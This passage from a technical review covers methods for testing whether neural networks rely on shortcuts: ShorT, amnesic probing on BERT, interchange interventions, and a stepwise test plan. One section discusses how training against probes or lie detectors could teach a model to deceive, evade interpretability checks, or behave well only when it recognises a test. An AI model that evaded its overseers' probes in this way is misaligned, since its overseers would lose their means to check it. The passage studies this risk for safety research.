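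In skin photographs, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly, and its errors depended heavily on age (s was between 0.058 and 0.076). But the correlation between encoding and unfairness was −0.177 (p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause of the unfairness and suggest other causes, such as a condition that looks different in some groups or uneven label quality. This negative result is less certain than it seems, because −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the X-ray data.

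ShorT compares many retrained networks, so it tests a training set-up and does not measure how strongly any one network relies on age. It requires labels for the attribute, enough patients in every group, and a range of factors that moves encoding from weak to strong. In simulations, the seed alone sometimes changed encoding considerably. Kumar and colleagues found that gradient reversal can damage related features, so a correlation could also have another cause. The method can also miss reliance on age that leaves error rates equal across ages.

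### Changing values inside the model

When researchers can locate a feature inside a model, they can change it there. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes it. Elazar and colleagues used two controls: they compared the damage with that from random deletions, and they supplied the correct labels for the deleted property, which should restore accuracy. The second control is weaker because they retrained later layers on the supplied labels, and retraining can make up for other damage.

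*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on BERT, comparing the original deletion method with mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes only the direction between that class's average internal state and the average of the rest. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any deletion.

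| Property deleted | Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | Original | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Original | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | Original | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
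| Coarse parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The original method failed the random control for two of the three properties. This is unsurprising, since BERT's internal state has only 768 numbers per word and the method removed nearly all the information in it. All three properties passed with two precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. BERT seems to use all three, but less than the original method suggested. For coarse parts of speech, the loss was 7 points instead of 21. All these methods delete only information that a linear probe could find.

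An interchange intervention replaces a value instead of deleting it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, then on 4, 5 and 6. They copy the value that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If the network uses the value that way, it outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it multiplies the value by zero, as in the earlier example, the output remains 6. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the output of the proposed rule. To test whether a model ignores a shortcut such as the background, the proposed rule would be that swapping the background's value never changes the answer.

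Researchers first have to find where the model holds the feature, and methods such as *PLOT* (2026) help narrow the search. But a search that is too flexible can find a meaningless match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map between internal states and variables can match any network to any rule. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy with language models that had random parameters and could not do the task.

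Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but the test may then miss features that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes such features in small networks but reports no known case of one playing a causal role in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a simple control.

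A swap can also produce an internal state that never occurs in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for studying models that score other models' outputs, cites *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) for the finding that such states cause a non-trivial share of large effects. The toolkit measures how unusual a state a is by

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

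where μ is the average normal state and Σ describes how normal states vary. By default it flags values above 2. The threshold should depend on the size of the state, because for 100 independent numbers an entirely normal state has a D of about 10.

### Using the same tools to train and to test

Researchers can also turn an intervention test into an auxiliary objective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks on interchange interventions, and *CAuSE* (2025) gives the loss as

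L = D_KL(P₁ | P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the output probabilities of the network and of the model it should match, after the same swap, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. Unlike a second prediction task, this loss depends on how later layers use a value, so it trains reliance directly. But a good score on such swaps is then no longer independent evidence that the training worked.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on the internal states of advanced language models at all. The usual argument against it is that developers need interpretability tools, which examine those states, as a final check for deception. A model rewarded for satisfying a lie detector may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. One commenter on an essay by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this as losing the last place to look. Developers who train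 on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check its internal states, but if they train on those too, they may have no check left.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues for studying this use of internals before ruling it out. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but never for internal states. Some aims may also be easier to specify in terms of internal states, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it recognises a test. Nanda expects these methods to work best when the data permit both a wanted and an unwanted solution, because the intervention then only has to be harder to get around than the wanted solution is to learn. Nanda also doubts that interpretability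 is yet reliable enough to be the final check.

Goodfire proposes that developers use tools that need few resources, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and keep those that need more for the audit. The audit tools could include AI agents that investigate a model, or language models that answer questions about another model's internal state. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and accepts that they need extensive testing. It also acknowledges that tools that share an assumption about how models store information may all fail together.

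Some evidence suggests that a tool not used in training can detect what the training tool misses. Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier detected information that the adversarial head no longer could, and Ferreira and colleagues' other attribution methods showed little of the improvement that attention did. In both cases, training made only the tool it used less reliable. However, both experiments used small models, and neither tested a model that might recognise an audit.

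The details of training probably matter as well. Nanda worries more about probes that developers retrain throughout training than about frozen ones, because repeated retraining rewards the model for becoming hard to probe in general, whereas a new probe may still work after training against a frozen one. A commenter replied that if new linear probes have so far been able to find a feature after the model moved it, they may continue to do so. Nanda is less concerned about probes that only supply rewards, as in Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations, because the model receives no gradient through the probe. A commenter disagrees and expects rewards to teach the model ways of evading many probes at once. Nanda says that only experiments can answer these questions.

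The strongest objection, from a commenter, is that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda responds that outside researchers could easily test for this, but adds that their studies would also have to show either that the technique fails at its purpose or that the tool it breaks was important. That is a high standard for critics to meet before a technique comes into use.

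If an image classifier has a known shortcut, developers can avoid much of this dispute by testing the model on paired inputs they never used in training. This test requires no interpretability tool.

### An order for the tests

Designers should train several networks with the auxiliary term and several without it, using the same seeds for both groups. They should also train a third group with shuffled auxiliary labels to test whether the labels' content matters. They should set the thresholds in advance and keep the final test data out of every earlier decision, including the choice of λ.

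| Step | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure the auxiliary loss on new data | The head does no better than guessing, or no better than with shuffled labels |
| 2 | Train a new probe for the intended feature, with a control suited to the data | The probe does no better than its control |
| 3 | Inspect attribution maps and errors for other possible shortcuts | A suspicious feature appears and nobody tests it in the later steps |
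| 4 | Test at several strengths of association between shortcut and label, including none and reversed | Accuracy within each class rises or falls with the association by more than the variation between seeds |
| 5 | Flip only the shortcut, then only the intended feature | Flipping the shortcut changes outputs more than a harmless edit of the same size, or flipping the intended feature changes them no more than that edit |
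| 6 | If nobody can edit the shortcut, vary how strongly networks encode it | Differences in error between groups grow with the encoding |
| 7 | Swap the internal values for each feature, using a tool that played no part in training | Swapping the shortcut's value changes outputs more than a random swap of the same size, or swapping the intended feature's value does not |
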